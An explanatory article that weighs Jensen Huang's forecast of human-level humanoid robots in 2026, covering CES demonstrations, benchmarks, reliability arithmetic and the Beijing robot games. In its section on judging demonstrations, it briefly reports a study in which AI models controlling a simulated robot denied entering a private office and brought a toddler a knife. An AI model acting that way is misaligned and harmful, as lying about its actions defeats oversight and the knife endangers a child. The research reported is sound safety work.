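# Jensen Huang's forecast of human-level humanoid robots in 2026, and how it had fared by December

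## What Jensen Huang forecast at CES in January 2026

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. On Tuesday 6 January 2026, at a press session alongside the CES technology show in Las Vegas, someone asked him how long humanoid robots would take to match human-level ability, and he answered, "This year." Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape, with a torso, two arms and a head. Most also have legs, though several at CES moved on wheels.

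Huang's answer includes a date, so anyone can check it once the year is over, but what would count as success is less clear. "Human-level" means matching people at physical tasks, and in the openly available reports of the session, Huang does not specify which tasks, which people, or how often a robot would have to succeed.

### The question and the answer

Huang gave Nvidia's keynote on Monday 5 January. The next day he took questions from 200 journalists and analysts for 90 minutes in a Las Vegas hotel, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'* (2026). He had no notes and covered 25 topics, according to GamesBeat's *The AI and gaming world according to Jensen Huang* (2026). The robot forecast was one quick reply among many, and Nvidia probably hadn't prepared it.

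GamesBeat offers the full transcript only to paying members. *Jensen Huang discusses the economics of inference, power delivery, and more*, from Tom's Hardware, says that the site could not share its full transcript, and the published extracts include nothing about robots. The public record of the exchange therefore consists of reporters' paraphrases with a few quotations.

The fullest open account, an article on the technology site TechSpot (2026), quotes Huang's answer but only paraphrases the question, which was how long it would take humanoid robots to "match human-level ability". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'*, written by a reporter who was in the room, gives a slightly different version, in which Huang expects to see robots with human-level skills "this year" and work is under way on locomotion, articulation and fine motor skills. Particle.news'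 *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Touts 'AI Immigrant' Robots at CES*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Huang told the broadcaster Sky News that robots with "human-type capabilities" could arrive in 2026. That may be the same exchange or a separate one.

These wordings differ in strength. A robot that matches human-level ability would have to keep up with people across a broad range of tasks. A robot with human-level skills might need only a few of them, and "human-type capabilities" could describe a machine that does the same kinds of things as a person, but badly. Because Huang replied in two words, nearly all the content of the forecast comes from the question, which nobody has published word for word outside a paywall. TechSpot's version is the most specific and the one most readers can check, so it is the sensible standard for judging the forecast, though Huang may have been answering a weaker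 question.

*Are human-level robots arriving in 2026?*, an unsigned news item, reports that Huang based his forecast on how fast the technology was moving. It also quotes him as saying, "You're going to see some pretty amazing things." He does not appear to have pointed to a particular robot, test result or product.

Headline writers then varied the wording. TechSpot's headline for Skye Jacobs's article, *Jensen Huang is calling it* (2026), ended with "Human-like robots arrive in 2026", and "human-like" could just as well refer to a robot's shape. Two summaries of what looks like the same news report differ in how certain their titles are. The Gentle Light used *Robots with human-type capabilities may appear this year, says Nvidia CEO*, while AllMind AI used *Robots with human-type capabilities are coming this year, says Nvidia CEO*, without the uncertainty.

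The rest of the discussion suggests that Huang had jobs in mind. He put the global labour shortage at tens of millions of workers and said economies would need "AI immigrants" to help on manufacturing floors and do work that people have decided they no longer want. To fill that gap, a robot has to do a worker's job for a whole shift, which takes much more than performing well on a stage. His forecast was about what robots can do, which is separate from how soon companies will buy them in large numbers. In March 2025 he had called wide use "a few-years-away problem", as Nellis (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO*.

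### Hands, motors and touch

In the same session Huang described a large obstacle to his forecast. He said fine motor skills are extremely hard because "building a hand is hard" and "the motor technology is hard." He added that people use touch as well as sight, whereas "the robot only has eyes, so it needs to have touch." According to Tom's Hardware, he also said that Nvidia was developing technology in that area and that he knew the rest of the industry was too.

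Huang's description, "only has eyes", fits the typical robot of January 2026, but not every one. In *New frontiers in robotics at CES 2026* (Hickson, 2026), the usual set-up is still several cameras, often with one on the wrist, feeding a vision-language-action model, which is an AI model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. But Henry Hickson, a researcher at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory who toured the show, found that developers were increasingly fitting hands with touch sensors and using AI models that take touch as an input.

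According to TechSpot, he also predicted the order in which the problems would be solved. He expected whole-body mobility first, because progress there had been so rapid, then gross movement and grasping, and finally fine dexterity, the skilled handling of objects with the fingers. The article gives no dates for these stages.

"This year" could mean that all three stages would be complete by the end of December 2026, or that the early ones would be and the hands would come later. The second reading makes Huang more consistent, but it also makes the forecast much less meaningful, because most manual jobs need hands. The publicly available accounts don't show him withdrawing the date when he discussed fingers. The plainer reading is that he considered hands difficult but still expected the problem to be solved within the year.

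### The "ChatGPT moment"

The day before, Nvidia made a claim that is easy to confuse with this forecast, about a "ChatGPT moment" for robots. In his keynote, Huang credited ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, with having "awakened the world to the possibilities" of AI, so a ChatGPT moment for robots would presumably be a similar awakening. Sharon Goldman of Fortune pointed out that the models behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before it, and that the user experience made the difference. ChatGPT was also well below human level at many things in 2022, so robots could have their ChatGPT moment while still being much worse than people at most physical work.

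At CES in January 2025, Huang said that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was "just around the corner", a line Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO* used in its headline. A year later, NVIDIA (2026), a press release dated 5 January, quoted him as saying "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here." In his keynote the same day, he said the moment for physical AI was "nearly here".

Physical AI is Nvidia's term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world, in robots, cars and drones. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reported a third statement, in which the company again said the ChatGPT moment for physical AI was "here", with robotaxis among the first to benefit.

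The "nearly here" line appears to come from the narrator of a promotional film about Nvidia's Cosmos software, not from Huang. Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, attributes it to "Speaker 3", the label it also uses for the narration of two later films, and Huang starts speaking again when the Cosmos film ends. The same narrator says the physical world is "diverse and unpredictable". Fortune attributed both lines to Huang, reading the first as a sign that he was more measured on stage than in print and the second as an acknowledgment of the gap. Both lines were still part of Nvidia's script at its own event, but they are poor evidence that Huang personally had doubts.

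On stage, Huang said the market for self-driving cars was "fully here", while robots of all sizes were "the next era". This was more cautious than either the press release or the answer he gave a day later. The disclaimer under the release is more cautious still, listing "the ChatGPT moment for robotics being here" among forward-looking statements that may turn out materially different from what Nvidia expects.

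### What Nvidia sells to robot makers

Nvidia does not build humanoids. Its vice president Rev Lebaredian told Fortune in 2025 that the strategy was to supply the tools for building them, and Huang described those tools in the keynote. He said physical AI needs three computers: one to train the model, one inside the robot or car to run it, and one to run simulations. These simulations are virtual worlds with gravity, friction and inertia, where developers can train and test a robot before it is built.

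Developers use simulation because robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, and recording real movements is slow and expensive. A developer builds a virtual copy of the robot, uses the control software to run trial actions in it, and repeatedly adjusts the software according to the results before copying it to the real machine. Staff at the Chinese robot maker Unitree told Hickson that they deliberately add instabilities to their simulations so that the robot can cope when the real floor or motors behave differently. Cosmos, the subject of the film, generates realistic video from a simulator's rough output (Huang's example on stage was traffic), and developers can use that video as further training data.

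Nvidia has a product for each step of this process. Jetson Thor is its on-board computer for humanoids, and the Jetson T4000, a smaller module for robots and other machines, costs $1,999 per unit in orders of 1,000. Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab are its robot simulators. GR00T N1.6 is a vision-language-action model for humanoids. Nvidia publishes both GR00T and Cosmos openly so that robot companies can skip the most expensive part of training and adapt the models to their own machines.

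The open models presumably help Nvidia sell chips, since a company that starts from Nvidia's models and simulators has good reasons to buy Nvidia's processors as well. Huang was open about this, telling the keynote audience in a passage about carmakers, "My only request is use a little bit of NVIDIA wherever you can." Nvidia has competition from Qualcomm. Constellation Research's *Nvidia highlights its robotics momentum as Qualcomm makes its platform case* describes both chipmakers as wanting to be the dominant platform for robots.

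Nvidia therefore earns money when companies try to build humanoids, whether or not the robots reach human level, and a forecast of imminent success encourages companies to try. Bill Ray, chief of research at the market analysts Gartner, said in The Star's *Humanoid robots pour coffee, fold laundry at CES. Painfully slowly* (2026) that the most practical use of a humanoid so far had been to inflate its maker's share price. Huang's opinion is an informed one, since Boston Dynamics, LG, AGIBOT and NEURA Robotics all put Nvidia's computers in their robots, and he very likely hears about prototypes that the public does not. But it is also the opinion one would expect from a supplier, and he offered no measurements to support it.

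### The robots on the show floor

More than 140,000 people came to CES that week, and S&P Global's *Hands are hard, but robots give physical AI high five at CES* (2026) described what they saw as a "decidedly unhurried step forward" for robots. It matters how a robot is controlled during a demonstration, but this can be hard for spectators to tell. The robot may be replaying a fixed script, or its own software may be selecting its movements based on sensor data. A person may also be controlling it from a distance (teleoperation), either throughout the task or only when the robot gets stuck.

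Atlas, the humanoid from Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics, drew crowds four or five rows deep. It stands 1.9 metres tall and can lift 50 kilograms. At its unveiling it crouched, swept its limbs around and pointed, and for the rest of the show it picked up and placed objects in a mock factory. The team told Hickson that people were teleoperating much of the system because the software was still in development. Unitree's humanoids boxed, danced and did acrobatics almost nonstop, and Hickson judged that they were largely remote controlled too. Remote control can mean that an operator picks each move while a trained controller keeps the robot on its feet, but Hickson does not say how Unitree divided the work. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) describes another humanoid, at the Mandalay Bay resort, twitching through a preprogrammed wave.

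The household robots were slow. LG's CLOiD, a wheeled humanoid a little under five feet tall, loaded one piece of clothing into a washing machine on stage, "almost painfully slowly" in The Star's description. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Home Robot 'LG CLOiD' Demonstrates Housework at Pre-Booth Tour* found the demonstration precise but not fast, and added that the robot then guided visitors round the exhibition without incident. Tom's Guide's *I saw the LG CLOiD robot fold laundry at CES 2026* (2026) describes the robot spreading out a towel, trying to fold it in half and then in thirds, and leaving it in a crumpled heap. When a Gizmodo reporter visited, CLOiD began to malfunction and LG staff gathered round it, though it later went back to the laundry. These accounts could all be accurate if the robot's performance varied from day to day, which would suggest it was unreliable. SwitchBot's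 H1, also on wheels, could tidy a room and load a washing machine, but it too was slower than a person.

In at least one accident at the show, Jupiter, a 170-pound humanoid from Zeroth, stopped working while The Verge was filming it and fell face forward onto the journalist Jennifer Pattison Tuohy. Gizmodo's reporter concluded that the robots at the show failed to perform autonomously "again and again". Another Gizmodo article argued that a slow but fully autonomous robot deserves more respect than a Tesla Optimus humanoid controlled by an unseen operator. That seems right for judging Huang's forecast, because a robot that folds something slowly using its own software at least provides evidence about that software.

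The demonstrations closest to paid work were plainer. The British company Humanoid showed a robot on a large wheeled industrial base moving metal rings from one bin to another for its partner Schaeffler. Hickson called the demo smooth but did not say whether a person was controlling the robot, how many rings it moved per hour, or how it compared with a factory worker.

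## How to test whether a robot is "human-level"

Huang named no test for "human-level", so anyone checking his forecast has to choose one, and that choice goes a long way towards deciding the verdict. A humanoid might outrun every person alive and still be unable to load a washing machine. Four readings of his answer seem reasonable. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Reading A: some humanoid matches people at some physical skill.
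- Reading B: humanoids match people in whole-body movement generally, which covers walking, running, balancing, lifting and getting up.
- Reading C: a humanoid matches an average worker on a defined job for a full shift, without remote help.
- Reading D: a humanoid matches people across the ordinary range of physical tasks, including fine handwork.

The order is only rough, since a robot on wheels could meet C without meeting B.

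### What would meet each reading

Reading A has some support from the Tom's Hardware version of the exchange, in which Huang expected robots with human-level skills. Under A, a robot only has to match people on one fair measurement. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026). Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58. But this is a very low standard, because a machine that could only sprint would meet it, and whoever asked Huang the question was probably not asking about sprinting.

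The case for B is that Huang put whole-body mobility first in his order of problems, so it is probably the part of the forecast he was surest of. To meet B, ordinary production robots would have to climb stairs, carry loads, recover from a shove and get up after a fall about as well as a healthy adult, on unfamiliar ground. Records set by specialist machines would not be enough. The main objection is that B leaves out hands, which Huang discussed in the same session as part of the same problem.

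C fits the rest of what he said that day, about labour shortages and "AI immigrants" on factory floors. Good evidence for C would be a customer's count of the correct parts the robot finished in a shift, the usual count for a worker at the same station, and a log of every time a person had to help, reset or take over from the robot. The job should be one that people already do at that site, because otherwise the maker could design one around the robot. C is still narrower than "human-level ability", since fixed industrial arms have outperformed people at jobs such as spot welding for decades without being called human-level.

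D is based on a literal reading of the question, which TechSpot reported as being about matching human-level ability, without specifying a job or skill. To meet D, a humanoid would have to do well on a large sample of everyday tasks chosen by someone other than its maker, with people doing the same tasks for comparison. The sample would need to include housework, which The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats as the real test.

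Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but little of the work in nursing or general repair. That estimate combines the abilities of all kinds of autonomous machines, including self-driving vehicles and warehouse robots, whereas D requires one humanoid to do a comparable range of tasks. Anthropic also found that robots were cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, though cost affects sales rather than ability.

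D is the most natural reading of Huang's words alone, but C fits the surrounding conversation best. If humanoids meet only A or B by the end of the year, Huang will have been right that progress was fast, but his answer to the question will have been wrong.

### Questions to ask of a demonstration

Much of the public evidence about humanoids comes from videos and stage shows, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one, most importantly who controlled the robot. If a person controlled it remotely throughout, the demonstration is evidence of what the motors and joints can do, but the person supplied the judgement. Partial help is harder to assess, and a useful measure is how many times an hour somebody stepped in.

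It also matters whether the team rehearsed the task and whether the place and objects were new to the robot. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot policies (a policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into movements) on 12 simulated tasks, first in a standard scene and then with changed backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. The policy that scored highest in the standard scene got 21.98 out of 100 there and 1.57 in the changed scenes. A smooth demonstration in the maker's own setting is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot would perform elsewhere.

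Speed and the number of attempts also matter. An editor can speed up a film, and a robot that succeeds one time in five has about a 99% chance of producing at least one good take in 20 tries. Duration matters too, because a two-minute clip can't show how often the robot stops over a working day.

Finally, someone other than the robot should judge whether it succeeded. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put AI models in control of a simulated robot, in situations designed to provoke failures. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The same models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the situations in text, so a model's good answers about a task are poor evidence of how a robot will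 carry it out. The knife result also shows that a robot can complete an errand in a way that no employer or parent would accept.

### The physical Turing test

Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, has a test that sounds close to reading D. Humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* quotes it as "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task." He calls it the physical Turing test, after Alan Turing's idea that a machine should be able to pass as a person in a written conversation. In an example from Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks*, you leave for work, come home to a clean house and a cooked dinner, and cannot tell who did the work. The same page calls this test "far more elusive" than the conversational one because homes are messy and unforgiving. It says Fan expects the first breakthroughs in structured places such as programmable factories and automated laboratories.

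Fan's test is sensibly based on the finished work. In *evaluating embodied intelligence*, aiaroundus proposes a different test with the same name, based on how human-like the robot's behaviour seems, which has little to do with whether it can do a job. But Fan's test leaves most of the questions about a demonstration open. A robot could pass even if it took all day to make dinner or was controlled by a teleoperator in another city.

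The result also depends heavily on the task. In December 2025, according to globalchinaev's *NVIDIA Director calls Tesla FSD v14 first AI to pass*, Fan said that version 14 of Tesla's supervised driving software was the first AI to pass the physical Turing test. If driving is enough to pass, a humanoid could pass by doing one task well, which would meet only reading A.

### Reliability and throughput

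A success rate that sounds high can be too low for a job, because most jobs have many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent, and one failure ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 50 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. At 99.9% per step, it is 95.1%. To complete the whole task 99% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.98% per step.

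The assumption that one failure ruins the task is harsh, since people also drop things and pick them up again. A robot that slips on 1% of steps but recovers from nine slips in ten has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, so learning to recover can help as much as learning to slip a tenth as often.

Repetition has a similar effect to length. A worker who completes one cycle a minute completes 480 in an eight-hour shift. A robot that works at the same pace and succeeds 99% of the time fails about five times a shift. That may not matter much if it only drops a part each time, but it would if each failure stopped the production line.

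Throughput, the number of tasks completed correctly in a given time, counting stoppages, brings speed and failures together. Take a hypothetical robot that works at 70% of human speed, fails on 2% of cycles and loses ten minutes each time. One cycle takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43 minutes. Failures add an average of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 minutes, which makes 1.63. In 480 minutes the robot gets through about 295 cycles, and 98% of them, or 289, are good. That is 60% of the person's 480. Changing one number at a time gives an idea of what matters most:

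| Hypothetical robot | Good cycles in eight hours | Share of the person's 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% speed, 2% failures, ten minutes lost per failure | 289 | 60% |
| The same, with 0.1% failures | 333 | 69% |
| The same, with one minute lost per failure | 325 | 68% |
| Full human speed, 2% failures, ten minutes lost per failure | 392 | 82% |

For this robot, fixing failures in one minute instead of ten helps nearly as much as cutting the number of failures by a factor of 20. A remote operator could clear jams that quickly, which is a good commercial reason to employ one and also why reading C has to exclude remote help. The example favors both sides by assuming that the person never errs or takes a break and that the robot never stops to charge. A robot at 60% could still be worth buying, because it would complete 578 good cycles a day over two shifts, but it would not be as good as a worker.

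Confirming a high success rate takes many attempts. A robot that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of completing ten attempts without failing. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row, which takes five hours at one attempt a minute.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

RoboDojo addresses several of these problems on real robots, though these are pairs of arms, not humanoids. Each policy gets ten attempts at each of 18 tasks, such as plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. Testers restore the objects to a recorded layout before each attempt, and three evaluators score the attempt separately under double-blind rules. Official entries must also handle hidden layouts, so teams can't simply tune their software to the published ones.

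On 3 July 2026 the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts, while expert teleoperators using the same arms succeeded every time. The arms are therefore good enough for all 18 tasks, and most of the gap must come from the software. Unlike average workers, however, each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the training data.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that offers robot evaluations, tracks five benchmarks. In November 2026 the best policy could do 43% of their tasks reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five, up from 25% three months earlier. General-purpose language models, which control a robot by writing code, now hold the top two places in Playground's index. But on the real robots in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the best of these models fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks,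 and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground projects that this share will reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and both projections run well past the end of 2026.

Robots' Last Exam, which its developers opened to the public on 28 November, comes closest to reading C, although it takes place in simulation. The launch announcement, carried by Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0* (2026), describes whole jobs such as making milk tea, brewing coffee and working a till. An AI model gets roughly what a new employee would be told, with no step-by-step instructions, and the testers check the finished product. None of the nine leading models tested completed any of the 16 jobs when controlling a simulated two-armed mobile robot. Claude Fable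 5.2 completed five when it controlled a pair of free-floating grippers instead, taking about five hours on each.

The exam also shows how errors add up. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of 80 separate subtasks but only two of the 16 full jobs. The developers say this is because each subtask starts from a correct set-up, whereas in a full job the model has to work with the results of its previous step, such as loosely packed coffee grounds. Multiplication alone might account for the drop. If the subtasks are spread evenly, each job has five, and independent steps would give a success rate of 0.4875⁵, or under 3%, which is lower than the 12.5% the model achieved.

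To check whether simulated results hold on real machines, the exam's developers ran the same control programs on a simulated and a real pair of arms for three tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. The real arms succeeded 85.6% of the time, and their success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. That is reassuring for three short tasks, but it doesn't establish that results from a simulated five-hour job would carry over.

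Scores also vary greatly between benchmarks, so a percentage means little without the list of tasks behind it. Opus 5.5 completed none of the exam's jobs with a robot body, but 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that it came first among four general models on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, with 76.28%. RoboColiseum awards points for following instructions and understanding space, where the general models did well. All four trailed a specialised robot policy at practical handling, such as opening doors and pouring.

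Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with two three-fingered hands. Each model gets five practice runs per task, then is tested on ten new scenes, keeping only its own notes and code from practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Most adults could presumably load the dishwasher, but the published scores include no human baseline.

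Competitions test real humanoids live, so nobody can choose the best take. The Beijing games had 2,056 robots and 51 events, nearly double the 26 events of 2025, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) describes packaging, warehouse and cable-connecting tests alongside the races. These tests are closer to work than sprinting, but they are still far shorter than a work shift.

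The main thing missing from these benchmarks is long trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that benchmarks for general-purpose robots concentrate on generalization rather than repeatability, speed or safety. *X2Real* (2026) explains that testing on real machines is also hard to scale up because it depends on how many robots and test sites a laboratory has. None of these benchmarks compares how much a real humanoid and an average worker finish in eight hours side by side, so the evidence for or against reading C has to come from workplaces.

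## Walking, running and whole-body movement

Huang expected robots to master whole-body movement first, so his forecast was most likely to hold here. Humanoids improved quickly in 2026, and the fastest now outrun every human. How well they get around an ordinary building is harder to judge, because the year's big contests mostly measured speed on prepared courses.

### How a humanoid learns to walk

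Many teams now teach robots to walk by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. A real robot would break long before it had fallen often enough to learn this way, so teams train the software in simulation.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, describe an unusually simple version, developed at Amazon for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. It works like this:

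1. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot's body at once.
2. Each copy receives a target speed and turning rate, which change every ten seconds. One command in five is to stand still, so that the robot also learns to stand.
3. The robot earns reward for matching the command and for every moment it stays up. It loses reward for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily, and these penalties grow as it gets better at staying upright. If any part except a foot touches the ground, the attempt ends.
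4. The simulator varies friction, mass, motor response and delays, and shoves the robot every five to ten seconds. In the hardest version, the shoves come every one to three seconds.
5. The researchers copy the finished policy to the real robot.

The training takes 15 minutes on a single gaming graphics card.

The random variation in step 4 makes the last step possible. Unitree's staff described the same precaution at CES. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the coefficient of friction from 0.2, a slippery floor, to 1.5, and the mass of the robot's body from 2 kg below its nominal value to 5 kg above. The researchers then ran the policy on a real humanoid with no further training. That robot could not measure its forward speed directly, so the policy had to infer it from recent sensor readings.

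Robots need more guidance to learn to walk on harder ground. In *Walk the PLANC* (2026), researchers trained 4,096 simulated copies of a G1 on stairs and stepping stones. When they started a standard policy on the full stepping-stone course, it learned to stand still and stopped improving, presumably because standing was safer than stepping, so they had to start it on easier terrain. Their own policy, guided by a physical model of walking, succeeded every time on the medium-difficulty flat course, while the standard one succeeded 93% of the time.

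Reinforcement learning can also produce odd-looking movement unless the reward favours moving like a person. The robot that won a 400-metre final in August ran with its arms up near its face. According to the Free Press Journal, its developers said that this gait emerged in training because it put less strain on the shoulders. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by training a policy to imitate about three hours of recorded human movement, then extending it to speeds and directions that the recordings barely covered. With this policy, two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the G1 walk with a heel strike and swinging arms. The researchers found it about as robust and responsive as a policy trained only to follow steering commands, without human recordings. A person can steer the robot with a joystick, indoors or outdoors, while the policy controls every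 step and keeps the robot balanced.

### Why walking suits this method

A simulator can score walking at every instant, because speed and uprightness are easy to calculate. The consequences of a bad step also appear quickly. Reinforcement learning uses a discount factor, γ, to set how much future rewards count, which gives training a time horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions. Seo and colleagues found that γ = 0.97 worked well for walking. That is a horizon of about 33 decisions, or two-thirds of a second at the 50 decisions a second used in *Walk the PLANC*. When a robot loads a dishwasher, the consequences of putting the first plate in the wrong place may not appear for a minute or more.

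Walking also involves few unknowns beyond the robot's own body and the floor, and a handful of numbers can describe most of them. Each object adds more. *AdaptManip* (2026) trained a G1 to lift and deliver boxes, which required varying the box's mass, size, centre of mass and friction against the table. The robot also needed a separate learned system to track the box. The walking and lifting policies each took about a day to train on the same model of graphics card that Seo and colleagues used, though the training methods differ too much for a clean comparison. A box is also about the easiest object to handle, whereas cloth changes shape. Fingers often need more precise placement than feet, which can land a centimetre off target without trouble.

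### The 100-metre sprint

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place at Beijing's speed-skating oval from 22 to 26 August. According to the Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026), the humanoid model Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the first day, 8.86 on the fourth and 8.64 on the last, all faster than Usain Bolt's record. Tiangong Ultra had won the same event in 2025 in 21.50 seconds, according to ThePrint.

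Performance in other events improved about as much. The table combines official results from the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) with high-jump and 400-metre figures from Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026).

| Event | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
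| 400 m | 88 s | 45.66 s (small robots) | 43 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34 s | 2 min 22 s | 3 min 26 s |
| High jump | 0.96 m | 2.88 m | 2.45 m |

The robot jumped from a standing start, while the human record-holder, Javier Sotomayor, had a run-up. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* lists the 400 metres among the human records broken, but it must be referring to a different race from the small robots' final. The 1,500 metres may be the most impressive result, because the winner averaged 10.6 metres per second, slightly faster than Bolt's average over 100 metres.

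In April the Beijing government (2026) announced that the 100 metres had become a fully autonomous event, so the robots were supposed to steer themselves. The final rules, in the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), exempt "the 100m and 400m hurdle races" from the autonomy requirement. The wording is ambiguous, but given the April announcement it most likely refers to the two hurdles events and not the flat 100 metres. Neither document explains how the robots kept to their lanes. Even so, this is clear progress on 2025, when operators controlled many of the robots remotely. The task was still narrow, since a robot on a straight, empty track has hardly any decisions to make.

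Several runners, including the champion, failed to stop after the finish line and hit a padded barrier. Sparks flew from some of them, staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that one had caught fire on the opening day. The crashes don't prove that these robots could never learn to stop, because the organizers had clearly planned for collisions and a team training for a race has little reason to reward braking. Still, the record-breaking run ended in a way that would be unacceptable anywhere else.

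There are also doubts about how official the times are. Carveth (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19*, points out that nobody outside the industry ratified the opening-day time and that the federation behind the games grew out of the games themselves. Robot makers can also change a robot's body between events. Honor, a Chinese phone company, lengthened the legs of its humanoid Lightning from 95 cm to 105 cm. These are good reasons to keep robot and human records separate. But the robots' speed is not in serious doubt, because a timing error could hardly account for a 1,500-metre run more than a minute faster than the human record.

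### The Beijing half-marathon

One of Honor's Lightning robots, steering itself, won the 21.1-kilometre half-marathon on 19 April in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes. The human record was 57:20 at the time of the April race. Yomif Kejelcha lowered it to 56:51 in August, according to World Athletics' *Kejelcha regains world half marathon record with 56:51 in Buenos Aires* (2026), which is still more than six minutes slower than the robot's time.

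Another Lightning finished sooner, in 48:19, but a person controlled it remotely. The rules in the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 57:59. The official runners-up, also autonomous Honor robots, took about 51 and 53 minutes, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station. Only about 40% of the robots in the race navigated for themselves.

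The course had slopes, curves and narrow sections, but Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that it was a dedicated course that teams had mapped and rehearsed beforehand, and that support crews followed the robots. The winner steered itself but needed help at least once, when it crashed into a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up. razomua.media's *Robot Ran Faster Than a Human* reports that each team could have up to three helpers, who could step in after a fall, change a battery or switch to a backup robot.

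Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, compared this kind of autonomy to a car that can follow its lane. He saw no scientific advance in the walking itself and credited the faster times to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, also saw the race as mainly a hardware achievement. The motors overheat over long distances, which Honor solved with liquid cooling. Lightning's body is excellent for running but poorly suited to carrying heavy loads upstairs. It has huge hip and knee motors, a lean upper body, small arms and very light shins and feet, which saves energy at every stride.

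### Dancing and acrobatics

For dances and other set routines, developers usually reward the robot for matching a recorded human movement from moment to moment, instead of a commanded speed. Seo and colleagues trained a real G1 this way to perform a dance more than two minutes long. Correcting its balance throughout is difficult, but the choreography is fixed before the robot starts. A routine like this is therefore good evidence about motors and balance, but very weak evidence that the robot could work out how to move in a situation nobody had recorded.

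Ball games are more demanding because the opponent decides where the ball goes. Scientific American reported that one humanoid at the August games played tennis against a person and adapted to unpredictable shots, but the magazine did not give a score.

### Stairs, shoves, loads and falls

The evidence on reading B, which concerns ordinary production robots on unfamiliar ground, is more scattered than the race results and comes mostly from training and laboratory work.

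Stairs and rough ground look the most promising. The G1 is a commercial product, and the research described above covers both kinds of terrain. Standard training also includes recovery from shoves, and a policy that stays upright when pushed every few seconds in simulation has learned something useful. Performance on slippery floors is less certain. Developers include low friction in their simulations, but training with a friction coefficient of 0.2 doesn't show how often a real robot falls on a wet kitchen floor, and ice can be even more slippery.

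Carrying is harder than walking because the load changes the robot's balance. The G1's box deliveries show that a production humanoid can carry loads in a laboratory. The August games included a pentathlon in which robots had to carry heavy objects along a 100-metre track, according to Yicai Global's *Competitors at 2026 'Robot Olympics' to Quadruple From Last Year's Inaugural Edition* (2026). In the weightlifting, one robot crashed into the judges' table.

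The two most famous races of 2026 don't show that robots can get up by themselves after a fall, because people lifted the half-marathon winner to its feet and carried the sprinters away. Obstacles were a serious problem as recently as August 2025, when three of the four robots in an obstacle race ended up on the ground (CGTN, 2025).

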